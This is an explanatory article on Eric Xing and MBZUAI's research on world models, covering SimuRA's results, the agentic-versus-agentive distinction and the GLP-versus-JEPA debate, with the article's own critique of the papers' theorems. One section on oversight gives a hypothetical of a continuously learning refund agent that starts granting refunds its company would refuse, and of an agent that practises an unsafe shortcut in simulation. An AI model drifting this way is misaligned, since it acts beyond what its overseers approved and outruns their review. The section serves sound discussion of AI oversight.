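# Eric Xing and MBZUAI's research agenda on general world models

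## What a world model is, and what MBZUAI has published on it

In artificial intelligence, a world model takes a state of the world and an action and predicts the next state. An agent, which is any system that acts towards a goal, can use a world model to test an action before taking it. Eric Xing, a computer scientist and the president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, believes general AI will need a world model. Since 2024, he and his coauthors have published position papers on world models, as well as working models.

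The idea of a world model is older than their programme. Psychologists use the term "hypothetical thinking" for the human habit of imagining how a situation will unfold. In machine learning the usual starting point is *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They trained one network to compress the frames of a video game into short codes and another to predict the next code from the current code and the player's move. In one of their two games, they then trained the player entirely inside the predicted game. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design for autonomous machines centred on a world model, and much of what Xing writes is a reply to LeCun.

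Since then, the term has come to cover many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. It adds that even a rule that only chooses actions could be interpreted as containing a world model. So it matters which definition an author is using.

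### The definition

Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, put theirs in one line:

s′ ~ p(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the current state of the world, a is an action, and s′ (read "s prime") is the state afterwards. The probability distribution p(s′ | s, a) gives the likelihood of each possible next state if the agent does a in state s. The tilde means that the model draws s′ from that distribution, so likelier states come up more often. Running the model twice on the same glass, nudged towards the same table edge, may therefore produce a broken glass once and an intact one the other time.

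Researchers in reinforcement learning have long worked with the same object, which they call a transition function, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) introduces world models through that field. Xing's version differs in how much s and a may cover. The list in *Critiques* includes poured water, thrown objects, balance, pain, fear, other people's intentions, military tactics and the inheritance of traits over generations. An action may be a motor command or a request to a teammate for help. The paper states the goal as "simulating all actionable possibilities of the real world".

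*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* explicitly does not require a complete copy of reality. A model needs only the properties that matter for its purpose, as a weather model does. Xing and colleagues' definition sounds more demanding, but the word "actionable" narrows it. In their running example of a mountaineering expedition, a climber choosing a route can ignore the surface of the snow, while a climber choosing a handhold can ignore the map. Still, a goal this broad is hard to test, since any experiment will cover only a small part of it.

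### From observation to action

An agent that could see the true state of the world, and knew exactly how the world would respond to each action, could calculate which action to take. Go comes close to this because the board is in plain view and the rules fix the position after each move. For this reason, Xing and colleagues treat AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as a special case of their scheme with a trivial world model. A robot with noisy sensors must instead estimate both the state of the world and how it will respond. Xing and colleagues describe the decision loop for such an agent as follows.

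1. The agent receives an observation, o: camera frames, sound, text or other sensor readings.
2. An encoder turns the observation into a latent state, ŝ, which is the model's internal representation of the world's state. (The paper's own term is "belief state"; the hat marks it as an estimate.)
3. The agent proposes an action. Nothing has happened in the world yet.
4. The world model predicts the next latent state. From there the agent can propose a further action, and so on up to some horizon.
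5. The agent does the same for other candidate actions, and a critic, a separate function, scores each simulated future against the goal.
6. The agent carries out the action with the best score, receives a new observation and begins again.

The paper calls this way of choosing simulative reasoning. To score a simulated path, the critic adds up the rewards of its states, discounting later ones, and then adds a discounted estimate of the rewards beyond the horizon, known as the value of the last state. Because one action can lead to several futures, the agent averages their scores, weighting each by the probability that the world model gives that future.

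The paper illustrates the loop with a person, possibly a selfish one, who sees someone crying and wonders whether to help. The paper gives no numbers, so the ones here are made up. The rewards are those of the person deciding whether to help, and the simulation looks one step ahead.

| Proposed action | Simulated outcome | Probability | Reward | Probability × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer help | She stops crying and is grateful | 0.5 | +10 | +5.0 |
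| Offer help | She goes on crying but is grateful | 0.3 | +4 | +1.2 |
| Offer help | She goes on crying and the helper is worn out | 0.2 | −6 | −1.2 |
| Walk past | She stops crying on her own | 0.2 | +3 | +0.6 |
| Walk past | She goes on crying | 0.8 | −2 | −1.6 |

Offering help scores 5.0 and walking past scores −1.0, so the passer-by offers help. The probabilities come from the world model and the rewards from the critic.

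The quality of the agent's choice depends on the encoder, the world model and the critic. Suppose that the passer-by has just finished a night shift. The actions and rewards stay the same, but the state s is different, and the world model now gives the three outcomes of helping probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Helping is worth 1.0 + 0.4 − 4.8 = −3.4, so walking past is better. If the encoder had missed the tiredness, the value of helping would have stayed at 5.0 and the agent would have helped. The result changes again if the critic looks further ahead and counts a possible friendship worth 20, discounted by a factor of 0.9 to 18, whenever the other person is grateful. That happens with probability 0.2, which adds 3.6 and raises the value of helping to 0.2, making it the better choice.

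Real tasks take more than one step, and the number of action sequences to compare grows quickly with each step. Five options at each of ten steps give almost ten million sequences. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) keeps the same loop but makes it one of three systems, alongside one for quick reactive execution and one for self-regulation.

### Some technical terms

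A decoder, the reverse of an encoder, turns a latent state back into an observation, such as a video frame. The loop above can run without one. Xing's design, generative latent prediction (GLP), includes a decoder mainly for training, so that engineers can compare the decoded prediction with what the sensors recorded.

An autoregressive model uses its last output as part of its next input. Language models generate text this way, one word or word fragment at a time, and a world model can predict a sequence of states in the same way. An early mistake can therefore affect every later prediction.

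A diffusion model begins with random noise and removes it in small steps until an image, a video clip or a latent state remains. Different noise gives different results from the same starting scene, so the method suits a world with more than one possible future.

Model-predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning (RL) are two ways to choose actions with a world model. In MPC, the agent searches over sequences of actions at every step and takes the first action of the best sequence it finds. Xing and colleagues describe typical setups as looking 1 to 20 steps ahead and trying hundreds or thousands of samples. In RL, engineers train a policy, the rule that picks actions, by rewarding good outcomes. A world model lets them train the policy on simulated experience. RL does much of the computing during training instead of when the agent acts.

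### Xing and the Institute of Foundation Models

After a physics degree at Tsinghua University, Xing earned doctorates in molecular biology at Rutgers in 1999 and computer science at Berkeley in 2004. At Berkeley, he applied probabilistic graphical models, which break a complicated joint probability into smaller conditional ones, to genomic data. The world-model papers still use this approach, defining PAN as a product of three conditional distributions, one each for the encoder, the world model and the decoder. Xing joined Carnegie Mellon University in 2004, remains a professor there, and became MBZUAI's president in January 2021. He also co-founded the AI startup Petuum in 2016 and, in 2024, GenBio AI, which aims to simulate organisms to model medical treatments.

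MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models carries out the university's work on world models. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many uses. The institute has teams in Abu Dhabi and Silicon Valley, according to the Khaleej Times. It also builds language models. It released K2 Think, a reasoning model, in September 2025. A year later it released K2 Horizon, a family of six models, with their training data and code, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). One of the six is small enough to run on a watch, according to Combs's *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (2026).

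Xing's world model uses a language model as its backbone, so he is not an opponent of language models. The Deep View's *MBZUAI's PAN Arcadia redefines the world model* describes the institute's working assumption that the reasoning model makes plans, the world model provides a place to test those plans, and each model should improve the other.

### What has appeared so far

PAN stands for "Physical, Agentic, and Nested". It refers to both the proposed world model and the models the institute has released under that name. The main publications are listed below.

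- 2024: Pandora, a forerunner of PAN that joins a language model to a video generator, so that a user can steer the video with typed instructions.
- 22 May 2025: a preview of PAN, in which MBZUAI (2025) showed simulated cars in traffic, drones over rough terrain and robots laying a table.
- 7 July 2025: *Critiques of World Models*, the position paper with the definition and the decision loop.
- July 2025: SimuRA, an agent that plans by using a language model as its world model.
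- 12 November 2025: the PAN Team's *PAN* (2025), the technical report on the model.
- Late April 2026: PAN Arcadia, a research preview in which a user steers through a generated scene in real time with the keyboard.
- 22 June 2026: Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, turn from the world model to the agent that uses it.
- 10 November 2026: PAN 2, with open weights. gen-ai.news' *MBZUAI’s IFM Releases PAN 2, an Open 29B World Model* (2026) describes a language-model planner coupled to a diffusion model of 29 billion parameters. The paper, Xing (2026), in *PAN 2*, followed on 27 November.

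*Critiques of World Models* exists in two quite different forms, and a citation may refer to either. The first version, from July 2025, lists Xing, Mingkai Deng, Jinyu Hou and Zhiting Hu as authors. The third version keeps the title and all four names. A fourth version, listed by 17 June 2026 in PulseAugur's *New GLP Architecture Proposed for Generative World Models*, is titled *Critique of World Model: A Generative Latent Prediction Architecture for World Modeling* and does not list Hu as an author. The new title matches that of *Critique of Agent Model*, which the same three authors posted within days, so they may have intended the two papers as a pair.

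The abstract also changed, mostly in tone. In the 2025 version, Xing, Deng and Hou called a world model the "supposed algorithmic surrogate" of the environment, spoke of "much debate", and promised critiques of several schools of thought. In the later abstract, for *Critique of World Model* (Xing, Deng and Hou, 2025), they write of an "algorithmic simulator" and "much discussion", and say that they survey existing approaches and analyse their tradeoffs. They also name GLP, which the 2025 version introduced only in the body of the paper, and call its representations "stateful", a word Xing had already used in the title of a 2025 talk on PAN at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Both abstracts state the goal of a world model in the same words.

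### The positions Xing argues against

Some researchers think language models suffice, because a system that predicts text well enough will already have learned whatever simulation of the world it needs. LeCun agrees with Xing that AI needs a world model, but his joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the next latent state without reconstructing the observation. Others equate world modelling with realistic video generation, reasoning that a model could not render a scene convincingly without having learned how the things in it behave.

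## Whether language models alone are enough

Xing accepts that a language model can do some of what a world model does. In *Critiques of World Models*, he and his colleagues treat language as a latent space that people built up over generations to describe the world, and they expect a language model to learn to simulate events in that space. They doubt that a language model alone is enough when the system has to act.

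### Next word and next world

A language model samples the next word from p(next word | words so far), while a world model samples the next state s′ from p(s′ | s, a), where s is the current state and a is the agent's action. The world model therefore has to make a separate prediction for each action the agent might take.

The two are closer than they look. If the words so far describe a state and a proposed action, the words that follow can describe the resulting state, and the language model is then working as a world model. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *SimuRA*, call next-word prediction "formally akin to world modeling" for this reason. What they object to is the usual way of getting a language model to choose actions, which is to let it think aloud and then act. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* writes that method as

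p(a | ŝ) = Σ p(a | ŝ, z) p(z | ŝ), summed over z

where z is the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it settles on action a. Nothing in the formula requires z to contain a prediction or to mention a second option. A model could write three pages about a flight search without asking what the website will show after the next click. Simulative reasoning makes the prediction a compulsory step.

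The same paper argues that adding a reasonably accurate world model to any policy never makes the policy worse, and makes it better whenever simulation finds an improvement. It leaves the formal proof to a separate manuscript, but the reasoning is that the agent keeps its default action unless a simulated alternative scores higher. An inaccurate world model can make a bad alternative score higher, so the claim depends heavily on the model's accuracy. The argument also leaves open whether the world model has to be a separate system.

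Xing's group has softened its wording about the limits of language models. In the first abstract of *SimuRA*, Deng and colleagues blamed "the fundamental limitations of autoregressive LLMs". In the later version, they changed this to "practical limitations from black-box autoregressive reasoning" and explained in a footnote that they were criticizing a way of making decisions, not autoregressive models as such.

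### SimuRA

SimuRA tries out the argument in a web browser. It consists of five modules, each a prompted language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments).

1. The encoder summarises the text of the web page and adds the summary to a memory of earlier pages and actions.
2. The policy proposes 20 next moves in ordinary language, and SimuRA groups the duplicates.
3. The world model predicts, for each distinct move, a summary of the page that would follow.
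4. The critic rates each predicted page 20 times against the user's goal.
5. The actor turns the best move into a click or a keystroke.

Suppose the user wants a one-way ticket and the form still says "round trip". The page predicted after pressing "search" lists return fares, so the critic scores that move lower than changing the ticket type. SimuRA looks only one move ahead, so *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models in text, classifies it as shallow lookahead.

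Others had tried similar approaches. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* recommends simulation because an agent cannot undo many actions on real websites. *Web Agents with World Models* describes an agent that repeatedly buys the same non-refundable flight. It also reports that GPT-4o had no world model, yet SimuRA uses GPT-4o as its world model. Perhaps GPT-4o could predict web pages to some extent but needed the right prompt.

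Deng and colleagues ran three sets of tasks, mostly in November and December 2024. FlightQA, which they wrote, has 90 flight searches on live websites, each with three to eight constraints. They also used 100 questions from FanOutQA, which require an agent to collect facts from several pages, and 100 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated sites that includes a shop and a forum. They compared SimuRA with BrowsingAgent, an existing open-source agent, and with a version of SimuRA that skips the simulation and uses the first plan it samples.

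| Task | BrowsingAgent | SimuRA, first plan | SimuRA, simulated plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlightQA, correct answers | 0.0% | 14.4% | 32.2% |
| FanOutQA, accuracy | 17.0% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| WebArena, success rate | 12.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |

Much of the rise in flight-search success reported in SimuRA's abstract, from 0% to 32.2%, came from fewer action errors rather than from simulation. BrowsingAgent failed through action errors in 93.3% of its searches. SimuRA without simulation cut that figure to 1.1%, which alone raised the success rate to 14.4%.

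The useful comparison for Xing's argument is between SimuRA with and without simulation. On FlightQA, simulation raised the number of correct answers from 13 to 29 out of 90, a statistically significant difference, and the number of answers returned from 15 to 35. Returned answers were correct at similar rates, 83% with simulation and 87% without, so the gain came from returning more answers. Much of that gain came from escaping loops, since 40 runs without simulation ended because the agent had repeated an action three times in a row, compared with 17 runs with simulation.

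The other results are weaker. On FanOutQA, the accuracy gain is significant, but the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose only from 3% to 4%, and BrowsingAgent also scored 4%. The WebArena gain is four tasks in a hundred, which could easily be due to chance.

The version without simulation, which Deng and colleagues call a matched baseline, has the same encoder, memory, actor and underlying model but uses far less computing. If the simulating planner's 20 proposals contained five distinct moves, it would also need five predictions and 100 ratings, while the baseline needs only one proposal. A tighter control would sample 20 moves and have the critic rate them without predicted pages. Without that control, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from simulation and how much from having more options and a critic to rate them.

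Deng and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, as the planner without simulation. They scored 1.1% and 3.3% on FlightQA. In *SiRA*, a later account of the same system under a new name, Deng, Hou and colleagues conclude that "scaling internal compute does not substitute for explicit simulation". These two scores are weak evidence for that conclusion, because both reasoning models did worse than plain GPT-4o in the same role, which could mean that the prompts did not suit them. SimuRA is sensitive to how well its prompts suit the model. On FanOutQA, its simulating planner got worse with newer versions of GPT-4o, and Deng and colleagues suspect that further training had changed how the model responds to the same prompts.

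Xing's group has since moved the simulation inside the language model. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* describes SR2AM, a single model that writes plans, including predicted states, in its own chain of thought. To make training examples, Deng, Hou and their coauthors had an annotator model reconstruct the plans in reasoning written by another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. They then trained SR2AM further with reinforcement learning. The version with 30 billion parameters was competitive with systems of 685 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and it used 25.8% to 95.3% fewer reasoning tokens than competitive agents of its own size. These results are good evidence for planning in an explicit format, and they are also evidence that a language model can be its own world model, at least for tasks in maths, science, data tables and web search. If an annotator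 could recover plans from DeepSeek's ordinary reasoning, that reasoning presumably contained some planning already.

### From world model to agent model

In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing and colleagues broaden their criticism by asking what an agent needs besides a world model. They compare systems on five dimensions: goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. They call a system "agentic" if these come from prompts, tools and workflows that engineers have written, and "agentive" if they are internal to the system. Mingkai Deng, a coauthor, wrote on the paper's Hugging Face page that better agents will come from "models that can harness themselves".

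SimuRA itself is agentic by this standard, which makes it a handy contrast with the design the paper proposes, the Goal-Identity-Configurator (GIC) architecture.

| Dimension | SimuRA | GIC |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user's question | A hierarchy of goals that the agent breaks down itself |
| Identity | A name and description in the prompt | An identity that evolves |
| Decision-making | Simulation by prompted modules | Simulation with a separately trained world model |
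| Self-regulation | Plans at every step, under fixed limits | A learned configurator |
| Learning | None during use | Self-directed, from real and simulated experience |

An agent with the goal of running a conference would work out for itself that it needs a venue and speakers, and then what steps finding a venue involves. In an agentic system, an engineer might instead write those steps into a workflow.

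SimuRA's agent has its identity set by a prompt, which describes it as a web-browsing assistant that should admit when it cannot do a task. This description stays the same as the agent completes tasks, whereas a GIC agent's identity would change over time.

To make a decision, the agent simulates candidate actions and compares the results, as in the loop described earlier. The *PAN* report explains that the world model should be separate from the agent because the two learn differently. The world model learns by reducing the error between its predictions and what happened, while the agent learns from rewards for reaching goals. If the world model were also rewarded for reaching goals, it might drift towards predicting success.

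The configurator decides when to plan and how far ahead. SR2AM has a working version, which at each turn makes a new plan, continues the old one or acts without planning. After reinforcement learning, SR2AM's plans reached 22.8% further ahead on average, while the share of turns on which it planned rose by only 2.0 percentage points.

The agent would keep learning after release. A passage quoted by Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, describes learning as "continuous and endogenous". The agent would update its parameters from what happens in use and also train on events simulated by its world model.

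SR2AM covers the middle of this list. Its goals still come from users, and its training ends before anyone uses it. So the full GIC design goes well beyond what these experiments test.

The distinction between agentic and agentive systems also depends on what counts as part of the system. Xing and colleagues count the world model as part of the agent, although a model that engineers train separately and the agent then consults looks rather like a tool. Someone could equally count a language model's memory files and planning software as part of the agent, which would make many agentic systems agentive without changing what they do. *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) sets a much stricter standard, reserving full autonomy for systems that produce themselves, all of which are currently biological.

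Published reactions have been short and favorable. Downes compares the account of learning to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction*. DAIR.AI, in its summary, *Critique of the Agent Model*, welcomes the attempt to define "agent", a word that now covers everything from a simple loop with tools to imagined superintelligence. Neither examines whether the architecture would work.

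### Oversight of an agent that changes

Xing and colleagues describe agentive systems as more autonomous but still "under human oversight", and discuss auditability, control and safety. A structured plan would help an auditor because it sets out what the agent believes about its situation, what it will do and what it expects to happen. The auditor can compare the expected states with the real ones, and can also test a separate world model on recorded data without running the agent.

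The written plan is useful only if it affects what the agent does. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) suggest changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the final answer changes. SR2AM would be a good candidate for this test because it also reasons freely alongside its plans and might be acting on that reasoning instead.

Evolving identity and self-directed learning are harder to reconcile with oversight. An audit applies to the system the auditor examined. Suppose a company approves an agent to handle refunds, and over a thousand conversations the agent learns that quick refunds earn good ratings. It now gives refunds the company would have refused, though its instructions haven't changed. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) argues that users expect a software agent to keep its core characteristics while they work with it, and that drift harms its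 planning and execution. Learning from simulated events carries a further risk. If the world model wrongly predicts that a shortcut is harmless, the agent will practise it, and no real accident will occur during practice to correct the mistake.

Engineers could test each set of new parameters before releasing it, and they could keep parts of the agent's identity in a file that only people may edit. These measures are sensible, but they are controls from outside the model, which an agentive system is supposed to need less. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the trade-off in systems that rely on outside control, where an external runtime around a language model makes governance easier but creates a bottleneck in control. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) makes a similar point about driverless taxis, which leave people with less control because they have to make split-second decisions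 without consulting anyone.

Xing's group could reply that testing an agent between versions requires much less intervention than scripting its every step. That seems right for an agent that learns in batches, and the promise of oversight is believable in that case. It is doubtful for an agent that learns continuously, as in the passage Downes quotes, because people could review changes only after the agent had begun acting on them.

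### The case for language models alone

Perhaps a language model with enough training and computing time needs none of these extra parts. Nwadike and colleagues, several of whom also work at MBZUAI, provide some of the theory for this view. They define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the system has found so far. A single pass through a language model does a fixed amount of computing, so it cannot carry out searches that need more. Writing down intermediate steps removes that limit. They cite a result that an idealised transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can carry out any computation of t steps if it can write t words. Simulating several futures and comparing them is also a computation, so generating text word by word does not rule it out.

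They also reject the view, which they attribute to LeCun, that reasoning requires a world model. They write that this view "conflates the information a system has with the computation it performs". A person can reason well from poor information, or know a lot and reason badly. Mathematics, formal logic and many puzzles have explicit rules, and a system can reason about them without learning anything about the physical world. They add that even where a world model seems necessary, a system can learn much of the structure from language and other indirect sources.

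This argument works well against a definition of reasoning, but it is weaker against Xing's claim, which is about acting. In a puzzle with explicit rules, as in Go, the rules already give the next state for every move, but a robot in a kitchen has no such rules. Nwadike and colleagues grant that world models are often critical in embodied settings.

The abilities of current language-model agents pose a stronger challenge. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built on Google's Gemini model that acts in 3D virtual worlds. The agent reasons in text to choose suitable actions in worlds it has never seen. A separate world model also doesn't help an agent that cannot use it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports this failure in tests where, for example, an agent in a simulated room can request a preview of two steps forward.

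The agent in *SIMA 2* is evidence against any claim that language-model systems cannot act in unfamiliar interactive worlds. It is less informative about whether such systems need a world model. A system has to predict the effects of its actions to act well in an unfamiliar place, and anything that does this is a world model by Xing's definition. Gemini may well have learned one during training. If so, Xing was right that agents need to simulate, but it is still unclear whether engineers gain anything by building the simulator as a separate part.

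Success at a task cannot settle that, because it does not show how the agent chose its actions. Virtual worlds are also simpler than real ones, so an agent that navigates a game well may still be poor at predicting what happens when a robot's hand closes on a wet glass.

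## Xing against LeCun on how to build a world model

LeCun and Xing both want engineers to build a simulator for the agent, but they disagree about what the simulator should predict and how to train and use it.

### LeCun's case

LeCun set out his design in the 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He starts from the fact that much of what a camera records is unpredictable and irrelevant. A driver approaching a fork in the road wants to know which way the car ahead will turn, but doesn't need to know how each leaf on the roadside trees will move. A model that must predict the whole picture uses capacity on the leaves. LeCun would rather have it predict an abstract description of the next moment that omits them.

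JEPA has an encoder and a predictor but no decoder. The encoder turns the current observation into a latent state. The predictor takes that state, the action and an extra variable, z, and predicts the next latent state. The encoder, or a second one like it, also processes the real next observation, and training reduces the difference between its output and the prediction.

The design handles uncertainty in two ways. The encoder can ignore the leaves, so pictures that differ only in their leaves share one latent state. The variable z represents the uncertainty that matters. At the fork, z might be 0 for left and 1 for right, and running the predictor with each value gives both futures. The agent chooses its actions by searching for those with the best predicted outcome, which is model predictive control (MPC).

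Xing and colleagues summarize this as five claims, which they attribute to "a vocal school of thought", citing LeCun's paper. Their summary matches existing JEPA models more closely than it matches the 2022 proposal.

### Data: video or text

In lectures, LeCun compares a four-year-old, who has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, with a large language model trained on about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text. The child's figure assumes 16,000 waking hours at two million bytes a second. The two totals are nearly equal, and LeCun's point is that a child gets as much data in four years as a language model gets from an enormous body of text. Xing and colleagues instead present the comparison as an argument that the senses supply more data.

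Xing and his coauthors reply that bytes are the wrong measure of information. Most of a video frame repeats the one before it, while language packs a lot of meaning into few bytes. LeCun answers that repetition is useful, because a model can learn by predicting one part of a signal from another only if the parts are related. That is true, but it doesn't make a byte of video as informative as a byte of text.

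The stronger argument for text is that it covers things no camera records. Xing and colleagues mention justice, regret and reports of engineering failures. GLP therefore uses every kind of data, and engineers train its parts separately before joining them. For the mountaineering expedition, a language model could learn route planning from guidebooks and a video model could learn footwork from indoor climbing, so nobody would need footage of a whole expedition.

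LeCun could accept much of this. Nothing in his framework, JEPA, rules out text, although Xing and colleagues write that it "completely eschews text data". The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes a version, VL-JEPA, that predicts latent representations of text.

### Representation: numbers or tokens

LeCun prefers continuous latent states, which are lists of numbers that can vary smoothly. A planner can then calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted outcome, and adjust the action accordingly. Xing and colleagues object that continuous signals are noisy, and that people cope by sorting what they perceive into concepts such as "cat" and "Labrador". They want world models to do the same with discrete tokens, which are symbols from a vocabulary.

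Their Theorem 1 addresses the worry that a finite vocabulary might lose detail. It states that for inputs of limited size and any tolerance ε above zero, some finite code gives different token sequences to any two inputs more than ε apart.

Suppose a sensor reports three coordinates at each of ten time steps, and 1,000 levels per coordinate give enough precision. Encoding each time step as a single token takes 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000³, or 10⁹. Writing each of the 30 numbers as three decimal digits takes 90 tokens from a vocabulary of 10. A fourth coordinate would multiply the first vocabulary by 1,000 but add only 30 tokens to the second encoding. Xing and colleagues therefore recommend longer sequences over larger vocabularies.

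The theorem is sound, but it shows only that discrete codes can distinguish inputs, as any digital recording does, and not that they help with reasoning. Randomly reassigning the codes among the inputs would make them much harder for a model to use, yet the theorem would still hold. The theorem also does not compare tokens with continuous states, although *PAN* cites it for the claim that fixed-size continuous embeddings "scale poorly with world complexity". The 30 original numbers are themselves a fixed-size continuous representation that separates the inputs perfectly.

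*Agentic World Modeling* gives better practical reasons to use tokens. It says they force complex states to be built from reusable parts and allow exact probabilities in training, while continuous states handle rich sensory input without much hand-designed structure. GLP uses tokens for concepts and continuous embeddings for fine detail. LeCun's proposal isn't purely continuous either, since it suggests discrete values as one way to limit the information in z. PAN represents each predicted state as 256 continuous vectors, so it does not yet test GLP's mixed design.

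### Architecture

LeCun's well-known argument against autoregressive models is that their errors accumulate. If each word has a 1% chance of making an answer wrong, independently of the others, and errors can't be corrected later, a 100-word answer has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of being correct.

Xing and colleagues correctly reply that JEPA has the same problem, because it must feed each predicted state back into the predictor to predict ten steps ahead. They add that growing errors need not ruin a prediction. When a glass tips over, nobody can predict the path of every drop, but a model can still predict that the water will spill. This is a good answer to the 37% argument, though it is also LeCun's reason for predicting abstract states.

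Xing and his coauthors are less fair to LeCun about uncertainty. They write JEPA's predictor as ŝ′ = f(ŝ, a), which gives one outcome for each state and action, and then object that JEPA does not model uncertainty. LeCun's version is ŝ′ = f(ŝ, a, z), where varying z gives different outcomes. The criticism does apply to models such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, whose predictor has no z.

GLP divides prediction among three levels. At the bottom, a diffusion model predicts fine sensory detail, such as whether a foothold is secure. In the middle, a model predicts tokens made from sensory data. At the top, a language model reasons in words about long-term plans. A learned switch chooses among the three levels.

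LeCun also proposed a hierarchy, though Xing and colleagues leave it out of their diagram of his design. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) describes it as a stack of JEPAs, with the lower ones making short-term predictions and the higher ones long-term predictions. Both designs therefore have levels, but GLP's levels use different kinds of representation, and only GLP has a decoder. According to the same survey, hierarchies take more compute to run and are harder to train. This applies to both designs.

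The generative parts also have drawbacks. *Agentic World Modeling* reports that diffusion models produce photorealistic predictions but often respond weakly to actions. *Imagine, Don't Narrate* examines a different problem, using simulated conversations where the researchers know the hidden states, such as trust and resistance. Three generative language models learned how these states change, but lost 89% to 100% of the signal by the fifth step when they wrote out the future as text. This supports LeCun, although the models had only 117 to 350 million parameters. GLP could avoid the loss by predicting several latent states in a row without decoding them, but PAN decodes every step, re-encodes the result and adds it to the predicted state.

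### Training objective: the problem of collapse

The objective is where Xing and colleagues offer most of their mathematics. They compare two losses, or measures of error that training tries to reduce:

L_latent = E ‖f(h(o), a) − h(o′)‖

L_gen = E ‖g(f(h(o), a)) − o′‖

Here o and o′ are the observations before and after action a, h is the encoder, f is the world model and g is the decoder. The double bars denote distance, and E denotes the average over the training data. JEPA uses the latent loss, which compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of o′. GLP uses the generative loss, which compares the decoded prediction with o′ itself.

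Proposition 1 concerns collapse. If the encoder gives every observation the same latent state c and the world model always predicts c, the latent loss is zero, the lowest possible value, even though the model has learned nothing.

The proposition is correct, but LeCun discussed the problem in 2022, and JEPA systems add safeguards against it. One older method, described in course notes by Datawhale, makes the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first. Each update gives the copy's old parameter values a weight of about 99.6% and the first encoder's values the rest. LeJEPA, a newer method, adds a penalty that pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. The penalty is large for a collapsed encoder because it puts every state at a single point.

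Xing and colleagues call such safeguards hard to tune and hard to understand. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) partly answer the second complaint in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, where they prove that LeJEPA recovers the world's underlying variables up to a linear transformation. If those variables are position and speed, for instance, one can compute each as a weighted sum of the latent numbers. The proof assumes that the world's statistics stay the same over time and that randomness is simply added to each new state. A glass that might break only when it is near the edge of the table fits that assumption poorly.

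Xing and colleagues also worry that nobody can tell what a latent state contains without decoding it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) raises the same concern about latent models in general. Researchers can still check whether a latent state contains particular facts. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied H-JEPA, a hierarchical JEPA that steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. They trained a linear readout to predict the robot's position from the top level's latent state, and its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² of about 0.998. But a maze is an easy case, and researchers can only test for information they think to look for.

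Proposition 2 claims that the generative loss avoids collapse because, if the training data contain two different outcomes, some other encoder and world model will achieve a lower loss than the collapsed pair. As stated, this is false. Suppose the data contain only coin flips, with the same hand, the same action and an equal number of heads (1) and tails (0). A deterministic model has to make one prediction for both outcomes, and any prediction between 0 and 1 has an average error of 0.5. No such model can therefore achieve a lower loss than a collapsed model that always predicts 0.5.

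This flaw is easy to fix by requiring different starting observations or actions to lead to different outcomes, and real training data will satisfy that requirement. The bigger limitation is that the proposition rules out very little. In the proof, Xing and colleagues build a better model that is still collapsed everywhere except on two training examples. A low generative loss may well encourage rich latent states, but the proof doesn't establish that.

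PAN does not test the claim either. The *PAN* report argues that reconstruction errors continuously push the encoder to keep relevant information, but PAN's encoder is frozen during training, so these errors cannot change it.

### Training objective: Theorem 2

Theorem 2 is supposed to show that the generative loss is the stricter of the two. It assumes that decoding a latent state and encoding it again changes it by at most ε, and concludes that

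L_latent ≤ L_gen + ε

A small example contradicts it. Suppose the encoder multiplies by 10, so h(o) = 10o, and the decoder divides by 10, so g(s) = s/10. The decoder exactly undoes the encoder, so ε = 0. Suppose also that the true next observation is 1, which encodes to 10, and the world model predicts a latent state of 11.

- The latent loss is |11 − 10| = 1.
- The prediction decodes to 1.1, so the generative loss is |1.1 − 1| = 0.1.

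The theorem requires 1 ≤ 0.1. It even requires the two losses to be equal here, because the encoder and decoder are perfect inverses.

The proof treats randomness incorrectly. It relies on the correct principle that passing two random signals through the same process cannot make them easier to tell apart. But an encoder that multiplies by 10 stretches the random spread of each signal as well as the gap between them, and the proof stretches only the gap.

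The theorem does hold for an encoder that never enlarges distances. More generally, if the encoder enlarges them by at most a factor of K, then L_latent ≤ K × L_gen + ε. In the example, K is 10 and both sides equal 1. The third version of *Critiques* repeats the original theorem and proof, and the 2026 revision of *PAN* still relies on them. *PAN* also states the result backwards, saying that the generative loss "lower-bounds" the latent loss.

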